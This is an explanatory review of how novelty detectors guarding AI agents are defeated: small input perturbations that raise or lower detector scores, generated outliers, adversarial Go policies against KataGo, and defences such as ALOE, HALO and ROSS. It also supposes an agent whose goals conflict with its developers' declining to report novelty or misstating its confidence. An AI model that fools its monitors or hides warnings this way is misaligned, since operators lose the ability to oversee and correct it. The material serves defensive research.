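# Adversarial and strategic defeat of novelty detection in AI agents

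## What a novelty detector does for an AI agent

A novelty detector scores how familiar each situation looks and raises an alarm when the score falls on the unfamiliar side of a threshold. An AI agent is a program that takes actions, such as steering a robot or running commands on a computer. Developers add a novelty detector so that the agent can stop, ask for help or hand over control when it meets something its training did not cover. Researchers call that response abstention.

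A situation is in-distribution if it comes from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different one. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) noticed that earlier work had never defined OOD, so in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark covering about forty detection methods, they defined a source as OOD if practically everything it produces falls in a region where the training source produces practically nothing. A photograph of a car, for example, is OOD for an animal classifier. This definition excludes sources that overlap even a little with the training source, and many of the changes a working agent meets do overlap with its training. Most people in the field use the term more loosely.

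What an agent learned in training can mislead it in a new situation in two ways. First, its rules may stop working, often without any outward sign. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) gives the example of a medical model that confidently classifies cases it should pass to a doctor. Second, the agent may stay competent but pursue a wrong goal that it learned in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) argues that this second failure might be more dangerous, since a capable agent can do more damage than an incompetent one. It can also happen when all the feedback in training was correct, as *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) stresses, so developers cannot rule it out by checking the feedback.

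Telling an agent to be careful in new situations doesn't help if the agent mistakes a new situation for a familiar one. This matters most where a mistake is irreparable. Most learning algorithms try everything and keep what works, which is unsafe for a surgical robot. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies agents that consult a mentor instead, but such agents still need some way to decide when to ask.

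### One case in five steps

Responding cautiously to a new situation takes five steps. The agent receives an input, its network turns the input into an internal representation, a detector computes a novelty score, a person or system reports the result, and the agent or its operator decides whether to act or abstain.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) trained an agent on levels of the platform game CoinRun where a coin always sat at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The agent jumped over the coin and kept running right. To test whether a novelty detector could correct this, they let the agent ask for its next move from an expert, a second agent trained on the altered levels.

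The change is visible in the input here, since the coin is in the middle of the picture, though it takes up few pixels. Other changes are harder to see. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated moon lander, and one of its faults delays the sensor readings by a few steps. Each reading then looks ordinary on its own, because the lander was in that state a moment earlier. None of the eight detectors handled this fault well.

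In CoinRun, the failure seems to lie in the agent's internal representation. Trinh and colleagues trained two helper policies directly on the altered levels to find out how good an asking strategy could get. The helper that received the raw picture asked for advice 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The helper that received only the agent's internal representation asked 6.1% of the time with the coin present and 13.4% with it absent, mostly near ledges. They conclude that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. The evidence is indirect, though, because many coins in the altered levels sat on ledges, so asking at ledges was a good strategy anyway, and a helper may ignore information it does not need.

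One of the novelty scores was the probability the agent gave to its preferred move, on the theory that an agent in unfamiliar territory should hesitate. But an agent with no concept of a coin has no reason to hesitate when it sees one. The thresholds were percentiles of the probabilities recorded in training. A threshold that flagged 20% of steps in training also flagged very close to 20% in the altered game, so the score barely detected the change.

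A low score automatically triggered a request for help, but most requests came late, when the agent had already passed the coin and reached the far-right wall.

The decision to ask the expert was also automatic, and the expert took over for that move. Asking worked better than never asking. But asking at random moments worked significantly better than asking based on the agent's action probabilities, and about as well as using a separate anomaly detector that took the agent's internal representation as input. Detection therefore added no measurable benefit beyond access to the expert.

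Agents built on language models often write the report and make the decision themselves, which opens a further gap between having a warning and acting on it. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on pairs of tasks, one sound and one with a single flaw, such as two contradictory records, that should make the agent refuse or ask. The models got 80.6% of the sound tasks right and 59.1% of the flawed ones. When the flaw came to light only during the work, 74% of the failures happened after a tool had already returned the evidence. Few of these flaws are novelties in the strict sense, but an agent that detects a novelty must also act on the warning.

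### Score and threshold

The simplest detector needs no extra machinery. A classifier computes a raw number z for each class and turns these numbers into probabilities that sum to one. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest of these probabilities as the score:

S(x) = max over k of exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

A higher score S(x) means the input x is more familiar. The detector accepts x as familiar if S(x) ≥ τ, where τ is the threshold, and raises an alarm otherwise.

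An imaginary sorting robot knows bottles, cans and cartons, and raises an alarm when its score falls below τ = 0.70. A bottle yields raw numbers of 4, 1 and 0 for the three classes. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, so the score is 54.6 / 58.3 = 0.94 and the robot sorts the bottle. A car battery yields 1.5, 1 and 0.5 and scores 0.51, which raises the alarm. A spray canister is also new to the robot but happens to yield 3, 0 and 0, so it scores 0.91 and the robot sorts it with the bottles.

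That last number is realistic. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed pure random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%, because the exponential magnifies small differences between the raw numbers. The score still separated noise from digits fairly well, since real digits tended to score even higher. So the probability is a poor measure of confidence by itself, but it is usable for ranking inputs if the threshold is set correctly.

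Developers usually have only familiar data for setting the threshold τ. If they set τ at the 5th percentile of the scores of held-out familiar inputs, the false-alarm rate will be about 5%. They can't know in advance how many new inputs the detector will catch, because that depends on what those inputs turn out to be.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Suppose three familiar objects score 0.94, 0.85 and 0.60, and two unfamiliar ones, the battery and the canister, score 0.51 and 0.91. The familiar object scores higher in four of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.67.

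A detector's AUROC depends heavily on the kind of novelty. Near-OOD inputs resemble the training data but differ in meaning (a new species, for an animal classifier), while far-OOD inputs also look different, like printed digits or bare textures. Using the largest class probability as the score, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.76 on near-OOD images and 0.85 on far-OOD images for a standard classifier with a thousand categories. An AUROC of 0.76 means the detector misorders about one in four pairs of a familiar and a near-OOD image. They sorted the image sets into near and far partly by how hard they were for detectors to flag, which accounts for some of the gap. The near-OOD figure is still low, and the more elaborate scoring rules they tried on the same classifier raised it only to 0.78.

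### False alarms limit caution

A deployed detector runs at a single threshold, and it can perform badly there even if its AUROC is good. The usual check is the false-positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. In the toy example, the threshold must be just above 0.91 to catch both new objects, and the detector then also flags two of the three familiar ones.

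Mittag and colleagues found the same thing on their moon lander. When an engine control stuck, the best detector reached an AUROC of 0.92, but at 95% detection it flagged 51% of normal readings. Detectors can also respond too late. For a fault that exaggerated the lander's movements, the detector with the highest AUROC (0.93) raised its alarm an average of 297 steps after the fault began, in episodes with only 334 steps left to run. It was this slow because its designers had set the threshold at the highest score seen on normal data. Another detector had a slightly lower AUROC (0.90) but raised its alarm after 27 steps.

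"FPR95" has two opposite meanings. In many papers it is the share of unfamiliar inputs that are accepted when 95% of familiar ones are accepted. In others it is the share of familiar inputs that are flagged when 95% of unfamiliar ones are flagged. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes researchers for citing one another while switching between the two without saying so. The main benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), counted familiar inputs as the positive class, but its version 1.5 counts unfamiliar ones.

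An operator wants to know what share of alarms are genuine, which depends on how rare novelty is. Suppose an agent meets 10,000 situations, of which 100 are new, and its detector catches 95 of them. With a false-alarm rate of 51%, the 9,900 familiar situations produce about 5,050 false alarms, and one alarm in 54 is genuine. A rate of 5% still produces 495 false alarms, and about one alarm in six is genuine. If only 10 of the 10,000 situations are new, one alarm in 54 is genuine even at the 5% rate. For half the alarms to be genuine when 100 situations are new, the false-alarm rate must fall below 1%.

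Each alarm interrupts an expert, and *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that an expert's time is expensive. An agent that hands over half its work is also of little use. Operators therefore make the detector less sensitive until the interruptions are tolerable, and accept the resulting detection rate. They have to reduce the sensitivity further when novelty is rarer.

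### Error, adversary, agent

The errors described so far are unintentional. Nobody set out to make the CoinRun agent overlook the coin. Such errors don't change in response to the detector or the tests, so testers can estimate how often they occur by collecting more situations of the same kind, and an average such as the AUROC is a fair summary of the detector's performance.

An outside adversary chooses inputs to fool the detector. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-Hoc OOD Detectors* (Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes black-box attackers, who can only submit inputs and observe the outputs, from white-box attackers, who have full access to the network. Both can alter the input, and researchers usually limit the change to a perturbation budget, ε, which for images is typically 8 of the 255 brightness levels per pixel. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution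 Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) points out that the adversary can push the detector's score in either direction. Raising the score of an unfamiliar input gets it past the detector, while lowering the score of a familiar one causes a false alarm, which wears on the operator's patience. Average performance on random inputs is a poor measure of resistance to either attack, because the adversary does not choose inputs at random.

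The agent itself may also have reasons not to report novelty, for instance if its goals conflict with its developers' and an alarm would hinder its pursuit of them. Unlike an outside attacker, it receives the same inputs as the detector, may know that a detector exists, and controls its own report and next action. It also has some influence over what it encounters later because, as Mittag and colleagues note, every action an agent takes alters the states that follow. But it ordinarily cannot alter a score that someone else computes from data it does not control.

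### A separate detector or the agent's word

Who produces the report therefore matters a great deal. A separate detector computes its score outside the agent's control, from the raw input or the agent's internal representation. In a self-report, the agent itself states how unfamiliar a situation is or how likely it is to fail.

Models' self-reports are unreliable even when no one suspects a motive to mislead. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three coding models estimate whether a finished program repair was correct, with each model judging work by another copy of itself. One model predicted 77% success on average when the true rate was 22%. The estimates barely separated good repairs from bad, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Asking the models to look for bugs first lowered their estimates, but one of the three lowered them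 for good and bad repairs alike and became no better at telling the two apart.

An agent's internal activations often contain information that its stated answers and confidence leave out. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, planted wrong intermediate results in arithmetic problems and trained a simple linear classifier (a probe) on the internal activations of five small-model set-ups. The probe identified the corrupted problems with an AUROC above 0.98. The models' stated confidence collapsed to two values, and answers were wrong about equally often at each. However, the same probe was close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, found that internal representations predicted an agent's success better than surface signals did on three interactive benchmarks.

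Training can make a model's stated confidence more accurate. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes fine-tuning a model to state the confidence that a probe had read from its activations. On questions unlike those in the fine-tuning data, the average mismatch between stated confidence and accuracy fell from 0.54 to 0.11. That is a large improvement for a model with no motive to mislead, and it makes the signal available to users who see only text. But the agent still writes the report, so an agent with a motive to mislead could misstate its confidence.

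A separate detector has its own weakness, already seen in CoinRun. A detector that reads the agent's internal representation misses whatever the agent failed to represent, while one that reads the raw input has to learn which differences matter. The detector that Trinh and colleagues trained on raw pictures barely did better than the agent's own uncertainty at detecting novelty. They suspect that the coin's few pixels were lost among the backgrounds, ground colours and monsters.

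## How inputs are altered to look familiar

An adversary who wants a detector to accept an unfamiliar input looks for a small change that raises the input's novelty score. Call the input x and the change δ. With the budget ε applied to each brightness value of an image, the adversary's problem is:

maximize S(x + δ), subject to |δ_i| ≤ ε for every value i

The attack works if the new score reaches the threshold τ. To make a familiar input look strange, the adversary minimizes S(x + δ) under the same limit, aiming for a score below τ.

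Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, use traffic signs to illustrate how small changes can make an unfamiliar input look familiar or a familiar input look unfamiliar. The detector accepts a slightly altered mailbox, and the classifier then labels it a stop sign. The detector flags a slightly altered stop sign as unfamiliar, and the system fails to act on it. Both changes are too small to affect what a person would see, so the mailbox is still unfamiliar and the stop sign is still familiar.

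A detector's worst-case error is the share of inputs it would misjudge after some change within the allowed limit. Nobody can try every change, so an attack gives only a lower bound on this error, and a detector that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one.

### Why small changes are enough

A neural network's score generally varies smoothly with its input, so the score is approximately linear near any given input. For example, a detector might take only two brightness values, each between 0 and 1, and have a score of S = 0.5 + 3x₁ − 2x₂ in the region of interest, with a threshold of τ = 0.70. An unfamiliar input at (0.50, 0.70) scores 0.60 and raises the alarm. If the adversary can change each value by up to 0.03, or about 8/255, raising the first adds 0.09 to the score and lowering the second adds 0.06. The score is then 0.75, and the detector accepts the input. A familiar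 input at (0.60, 0.75) scores 0.80, and the opposite changes lower its score to 0.65, which causes a false alarm.

The slopes in this example are steep, but an image has so many values that gentle slopes are enough. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, has 3,072 values. If each value can change by 0.03, slopes about 1,500 times gentler produce the same gain of 0.15.

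Ordinary training does little to prevent this, because it never adjusts the score on altered inputs. *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a small network trained to separate a familiar cluster of points in a plane from unfamiliar ones. The network separated them very well but left little margin around the familiar points. Training on altered familiar points widened the margin, while training on altered unfamiliar points tightened the boundary again, so protecting against one kind of alteration can weaken protection against the other.

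Stoica and colleagues also suggest that a network behaves erratically in regions where it had no training. They added random noise to each image 25 times and measured how much the score changed. When CIFAR-10 was the familiar set, unfamiliar images had less stable scores. With the same scoring rule, the pattern reversed on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and on ImageNet, which has a thousand, and stability alone separated familiar from unfamiliar images worse than guessing. Erratic behaviour may therefore contribute on some datasets, but it can't be the general reason.

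The attacks above exploit scores that react too strongly to irrelevant changes, but a score can also miss a difference that matters. A network trained to tell classes apart tends to discard information that doesn't help with that task. Suppose the sorting robot's bottles are all 25 cm tall and its cans 12 cm. Height alone separates them, so the network may drop weight. If it does, a steel cylinder 25 cm tall and weighing ten kilograms has the same internal representation, h(x), as a bottle. A detector that reads only h(x) then gives both objects the same score under any scoring rule, so no threshold can separate them and the adversary doesn't need to alter the cylinder.

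The CoinRun agent's missing coin looks like a natural case of this. *FodFoM* (2024) addresses a related problem in photographs, where detectors are overconfident about unfamiliar objects against familiar-looking backgrounds. A network that learned to recognize cows partly by grass could easily accept something else in a field as a cow.

### Detectors under attack, 2020 to 2026

In 2020, Chen and colleagues tested common detectors by changing each pixel in both familiar and unfamiliar images by at most one brightness level out of 255. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the AUROC of the largest class probability fell from 0.92 to 0.10, and that of the best existing detector fell from 0.99 to 0.34. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, this detector accepted 4% of unfamiliar images before the attack and 99% during it. Detectors for traffic signs held up better, with the AUROC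 of the largest class probability falling from 0.98 to 0.73.

At an AUROC of 0.10, the detector wrongly scores the familiar input as more novel in about nine out of ten pairs of one familiar and one novel input. An operator can't fix this by inverting the score, because that would misjudge ordinary inputs and the adversary could reverse the attack.

By 2022 several groups had proposed detectors meant to withstand such changes, including Chen and colleagues' ALOE. Azizmalayeri and colleagues retested them, allowing each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range, which they argue still leaves the content of a picture unchanged. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 as the familiar sets and took unfamiliar images from eight other collections, including handwritten digits, birds and flowers. They attacked the detection score directly.

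The table gives their AUROCs for CIFAR-10. They retrained three earlier defences, OSAD, ALOE and HAT, for the larger budget, and ATD is their own defence. For each of the first four detectors, the table uses whichever of four scoring rules gave the highest AUROC in the last column.

| Detector | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
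| Vision transformer, no defence | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| OSAD | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| ALOE | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| HAT | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| ATD | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

Every earlier detector did worse than guessing when the attack altered both familiar and novel inputs. This is the hardest test because it effectively doubles how much the attacker can change, and it is too pessimistic for an operator worried about attacks in only one direction. Against one-sided attacks, the better defences scored somewhat above 0.5, which is still far too low to be useful, since even a detector scoring 0.92 produces many false alarms.

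In 2024, Lorenz and colleagues altered familiar images until a classifier mislabelled them, then tested whether 16 detectors attached to that classifier flagged the results. They limited the alterations to 8/255 on the CIFAR sets and 4/255 on ImageNet. Against the standard multi-step attack, 11 of the 16 detectors did worse than guessing on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, with the widely used ResNet-50 classifier, 12 had an AUROC of about 0.05 or less, meaning they nearly always scored the altered images as more familiar than genuine ones. This was probably because the attack left the classifier very confident in the wrong label.

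One detector seemed to be an exception, but it had picked up traces of one attack method rather than recognizing altered images in general. It uses the Mahalanobis distance to measure how far an input's internal features lie from those typical of each known class. On ImageNet, it scored a near-perfect 0.9995 against the multi-step attack, but only 0.53 against a single-step attack and 0.49 against one that searches for the smallest sufficient change.

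It is debatable whether a novelty detector should flag these images. Chen and colleagues argue that a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat, and therefore familiar. On that view, Lorenz and colleagues measured whether detectors notice tampering, not whether they detect novelty. Their attacks also targeted only the classifier, so the detectors failed against images that were not designed to fool them. Their proposed roadmap for testing leaves attacks designed against the detector to the last of four levels.

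Unprotected detectors still fail in recent tests. Stoica and colleagues (2026) attacked a detector that uses the largest class probability as its score, on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 2, 4 and 8 levels. The AUROC fell to 0.58, 0.25 and 0.04 when the attack raised the scores of unfamiliar images, and to 0.68, 0.49 and 0.28 when it lowered the scores of familiar ones. A newer detector, fDBD, measures how close an input lies to the boundaries between classes. At the largest budget, its AUROC was 0.18 under the first attack and 0.36 under the second.

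Detectors need to be tested against attacks that raise an input's confidence score as well as attacks that lower it. A method called PRO slightly alters each input to lower its score before testing whether it is unfamiliar, because unfamiliar inputs tend to lose more confidence. One version's detection performance was 0.56 against attacks that lower scores but 0.11 against attacks that raise them. Making the classifier itself resistant to attack isn't enough either. *HALO* (2025) reports that classifiers trained this way still detect unfamiliar images poorly if their training included no examples of such images.

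### Pictures made from scratch

The budget ε makes attacks easy to compare, but a real adversary doesn't have to respect it. An image generator can produce an unfamiliar picture without starting from any particular photograph. If G turns a code z into a picture, the adversary's problem becomes:

maximize S(G(z)), subject to G(z) being unfamiliar

Researchers developed much of the relevant technology to help detectors, by generating unfamiliar images for them to train on. *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) describes Dream-OOD, a method from 2023. It learns a space of image descriptions from the familiar classes, picks points in that space where familiar images are unlikely, and uses a diffusion model (a common type of image generator) to turn those points into photo-realistic images. *BOOD* (2025) also turns artificial unfamiliar features into images. *GOOD* (2025) uses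 an existing classifier to steer the generator towards sparsely populated regions.

*FodFoM* aims for pictures closer in meaning to the familiar classes. Detectors trained on its 78,000 images did better on average than detectors trained on 100,000 from Dream-OOD. This suggests that the closer pictures are harder cases and therefore more useful for training. The result is indirect evidence about attacks, because a picture can be useful for training without being likely to get past a deployed detector.

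Azizmalayeri and colleagues came closer to an attack when they built ATD. They trained a generator and a detector against each other, so the generator learned to produce whatever the detector currently accepted. They had it generate internal features because whole images are harder to generate and tell apart. An adversary would face that difficulty too. *GOOD* notes that a generator's training also limits the variety of outliers it can produce. Better generators would ease both limits, but a test with a fixed ε would not show the improvement. Stoica and colleagues leave attacks with generative models to future work.

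### Leading an agent into new positions

An opponent in a game can alter the agent's input only indirectly, by choosing moves that lead to positions the agent never met in training. The best-studied case is KataGo, a Go program that learned by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. Before each move it explores possible continuations, counted in "visits", and it continually estimates its chance of winning.

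Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. The opponent could query KataGo's network during training and play, but on the board it could only place stones or pass. It won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo plays well above the level of the best humans. At ten million visits, which takes over an hour per move on good home hardware, the opponent still won 72% of 50 games. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

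The opponent loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by leading it into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, which the opponent then captures. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, when it is too late to save the group.

KataGo has no novelty detector, and its win estimate measures confidence rather than familiarity. But many agents have no better signal for deciding when to ask for help. A rule that called for help when the estimate dropped would have been useless in these games, although in some the estimate swung wildly before settling, which would occasionally have given an observer an earlier warning.

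Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the best Go programs fail to represent ring shapes, a feature that amateurs learn easily. If so, the ring is another feature that the programs discard. However, Wang and colleagues compared positions that differed by a single stone, which either completed the ring or broke it, and found clear differences in a few channels of one late layer. So the network carries some trace of the ring, even though its win estimate uses it poorly.

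A person can also carry out the attack without computer assistance. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned it from the game records and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games on a public server.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer tried to repair the weakness by starting 0.08% of the program's training games from positions where the attack was under way. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the repaired program beat the original opponent in 94% of 2,000 games without exploring any continuations. Wang and colleagues then trained the opponent further against repaired versions of KataGo, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different form of the same attack.

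Further repairs had similar results. A version from December 2023, with over twice as much of this training, lost 65% of games at 4,096 visits to a newly trained opponent. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organization FAR.AI, reports that it lost 27% at 65,536 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated weakness in that version, in which KataGo gives away two stones for no reason. The developer added examples of both attacks to the training, but another new opponent beat the resulting version in 56% of games at 65,536 visits.

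Tseng and colleagues tried two more thorough remedies. They first alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The final version handled all the attackers it had trained against, but the next attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. They also built a Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network. It lost 78% of games to an adapted attacker at the same number of visits.

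The repairs had some effect. One new attacker beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but in only 4% at 4,096, and attacks on repaired programs generally needed more computing power per win. Wang and colleagues think it plausible that with far more training of this kind, exploiting KataGo would take too much computing power to be practical. So far, though, attackers have usually needed only a fraction of the computing power that went into the program they beat.

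Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go may be unusually vulnerable, but it also favours the defender, since the attacker has few legal moves and the program already plays far better than any human. In other settings, researchers can search for weak points without training an opponent. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one such method, MADRID, which looks directly for situations that a game-playing agent handles badly and works with any type of agent.

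### Why earlier tests looked reassuring

Several of the failed image defences had passed their designers' own tests. OSAD's designers had attacked only its classifier, not its detector, and an attack on one shows very little about the other. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues repeated that kind of attack, classification accuracy fell to 42%, but the detection AUROC stayed at 0.81, almost as high as without an attack. When they attacked the detection score instead, the AUROC fell to 0.54, while the classifier still got 78% of images right.

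Other tests were too narrow. Chen and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.91 for ALOE on CIFAR-10, but the attack could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range. Another defence, ATOM, was tested only against attacks that altered unfamiliar images. In the 2022 tests, its AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.16 when the attack altered familiar images.

Attacks also work better when the attacker has access to the detector. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues applied changes computed against seven other detectors to ATD's inputs, its AUROC never fell below 0.87. Attacking ATD directly lowered it to 0.69. *RODEO* (2025) reports a similar gap for another hardened detector, which scored 0.87 without an attack, 0.86 against an attacker with no access to the network, and about 0.70 against one with full access.

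The AUROC can understate the damage here too. In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025), raising the perturbation budget to 16/255 doubled the false-positive rate but lowered the AUROC by less than 7%.

Security researchers therefore ask for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. In their work on repairing KataGo, Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power, so a test that reuses an old attack mostly measures whether the defender has seen it before. Adaptive tests take a lot of computing power, which may be why designers skip them. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as defending against them. Researchers are starting to test language-model agents this way too. *AutoDojo* (2026) adapts its attack to each defence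 it tests, and found that restricting where an agent's tool inputs may come from withstood attacks better than trying to detect malicious text.

Even an adaptive test can be weak. Stoica and colleagues designed an attack specifically against their own hardened detector, but it did less damage than the ordinary attack on the underlying score, leaving the AUROC about three points higher. They attribute this to the random noise their detector adds, which makes it harder for the attacker to estimate the slope of the score. But an attacker who knows the defence can still use the ordinary attack, so the best adaptive attack must be at least as strong. The attack they designed was therefore not the best one available, and how much damage a better one would do remains unknown.

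## Detectors hardened against altered inputs

Researchers protect novelty detectors against crafted inputs in three main ways: training the network on altered examples, smoothing the score over random noise, and proving a limit on how far any allowed change can move the score. They can measure how well training and smoothing work only by attacking the detector, but a proof covers every attack that stays within the allowed changes, including unknown ones.

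### Training on altered examples

In adversarial training, an algorithm attacks the network throughout its training. At each step it searches for the change within the budget ε that does the most damage, and the network then adjusts to handle the changed input. ALOE, the defence that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2020, does this with familiar and unfamiliar images together. The unfamiliar images come from a large collection scraped from the web and stand in for whatever the detector will meet later. Training minimizes a sum of two averages:

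average over familiar x of [max over δ of −log p_y(x + δ)] + λ · average over unfamiliar x′ of [max over δ of H(u, p(x′ + δ))]

Here p_y is the probability the network gives to the correct class y. H(u, p) is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution u over all classes and the network's output p, and it is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability. The weight λ is 0.5. The network therefore learns to classify familiar images correctly under attack and to spread its probability evenly across classes for unfamiliar ones.

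In a CIFAR-10 test where an attacker could change pixels in both familiar and unfamiliar images by up to one brightness level, training on altered familiar images alone gave an AUROC of 0.67. Adding unaltered unfamiliar images to the training raised it to 0.78, and altering those as well raised it to 0.91. Even then, at the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, the detector accepted 54% of the unfamiliar ones, compared with 5% without an attack.

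A toy model in *HALO* shows why making the classifier robust doesn't make the detector robust. Familiar points come from two squares in a plane, one for each class, and unfamiliar training points come from two more squares near opposite corners. Each square is 3 units wide, and the attacker can move a point by up to 1.5 units along each axis. The areas within reach of familiar and unfamiliar points don't overlap, so a perfect detector exists. A small network trained without attacks sorts the original points perfectly, but the attacker can move some of them across its boundaries. If the training attacks only familiar points, the network learns the right class everywhere within reach of them, but it still accepts some points within reach of the unfamiliar squares because it wasn't trained to stay undecided there. If the training attacks only unfamiliar points, the network instead makes errors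 within reach of the familiar squares, and only training with both kinds of attack prevents both problems.

HALO, the training method, also attacks both kinds of image, but it separates being right from being stable. Its losses for a familiar image x and an unfamiliar image x′ are:

familiar: −log p_y(x) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)) + γ · helper term

unfamiliar: KL(p(x′), u) + β · max over δ of KL(p(x′), p(x′ + δ))

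KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The first term in each line concerns the unaltered image, and the second penalizes any change in the probabilities under attack. Designers use β to balance the two. The helper term applies twice the attack's change to a familiar image and gives the result the label that an ordinary network assigns to the image after a single change. This discourages safety margins wider than the attack requires, which would reduce accuracy.

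The table averages the AUROCs reported in *HALO* over six unfamiliar image sets, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and a perturbation limit of 8/255. Outlier exposure trains on unfamiliar images but doesn't attack them, and TRADES hardens only the classifier.

| Training method | No attack | Familiar images altered | Unfamiliar images altered | Both altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
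| TRADES | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| ALOE | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.36 |
| ATD | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| HALO | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.62 |

TRADES was trained without unfamiliar images, yet it was more robust than ALOE when both familiar and unfamiliar images were altered. The toy model's conclusion is therefore somewhat too strong, since on photographs a robust classifier does provide some robustness in detection. But TRADES detects unfamiliar images poorly even when no images are altered.

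ATD scores lower here than in its designers' tests, partly because this version trained without the extra images they used. When both methods trained with extra images, HALO's lead on tests that altered both kinds of image shrank to 0.02 (0.61 against 0.59).

HALO trades some accuracy for robustness. Its network classified 84% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, while the same type of network reaches about 95% with ordinary training. Training took 75 minutes on one high-end graphics processor, or 23 hours for a version with extra images, so the method needs little computing at this scale.

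HALO does worse on harder data. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, its average AUROC was 0.77 without an attack, 0.52 under either one-sided attack (barely better than guessing) and 0.30 under both. HALO's designers suspected that the number of classes caused the poor results, but performance changed little when they trained on only 25, 50 or 75 of the hundred, so the reason is still unclear. On traffic signs, with photographs of textures as the unfamiliar images, HALO kept an AUROC of 0.98 under one-sided attacks and 0.94 under both. This is an easy case because textures look nothing like traffic signs, but it is still useful for a narrow system such as a sign reader.

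HALO's tests were adaptive in the basic sense that the attacker had full access to the network and targeted what the detector measures, which is how evenly the network spreads its probabilities. Increasing the attack from 40 to 120 steps lowered the AUROC by less than 0.001. Attacks that don't use the score's gradient, and attacks computed against ATD and reused on HALO, did less damage than the direct attack. They should have done more if HALO were only hiding its gradients from the attacker.

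The evidence for SaGD, the method in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, is weaker than it appears from its scores. SaGD trains on altered familiar images and needs no unfamiliar ones. It maps images into two curved spaces, trains the network so that small changes to its weights don't sharply raise the loss, and scores an input by its distance to nearby training images. Its AUROC averaged 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and 0.88 on CIFAR-100 across one test without an attack and five with different attacks, compared with 0.87 and 0.77 for ATD.

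On CIFAR-100, however, four of the five attacks slightly raised SaGD's AUROC. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a well-aimed attack should never help the detector. These attacks came from a standard toolbox and are designed to change a classifier's label, not an image's distance to training images. OSAD also looked strong under that kind of test, but no longer did once its detection score was attacked.

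### Smoothing the score over noisy copies

Retraining is expensive for large networks and impossible for anyone who can't change the weights. ROSS, which Stoica and colleagues introduced in 2026, works with an existing network and an existing novelty score. It has four steps:

1. Make 25 copies of the input and add random noise to each, with a standard deviation of σ = 0.1.
2. Score every copy and take the median, m. A few extreme scores barely affect it.
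3. Measure the spread, s, as the median distance of the scores from m.
4. Add a bonus for steadiness, but only if m is already above S₉₅, the level that 95% of held-out familiar inputs exceed.

The final score is:

S_ROSS = min(S₉₅, m) + max(0, m − S₉₅) · (1 + 0.05 / s)

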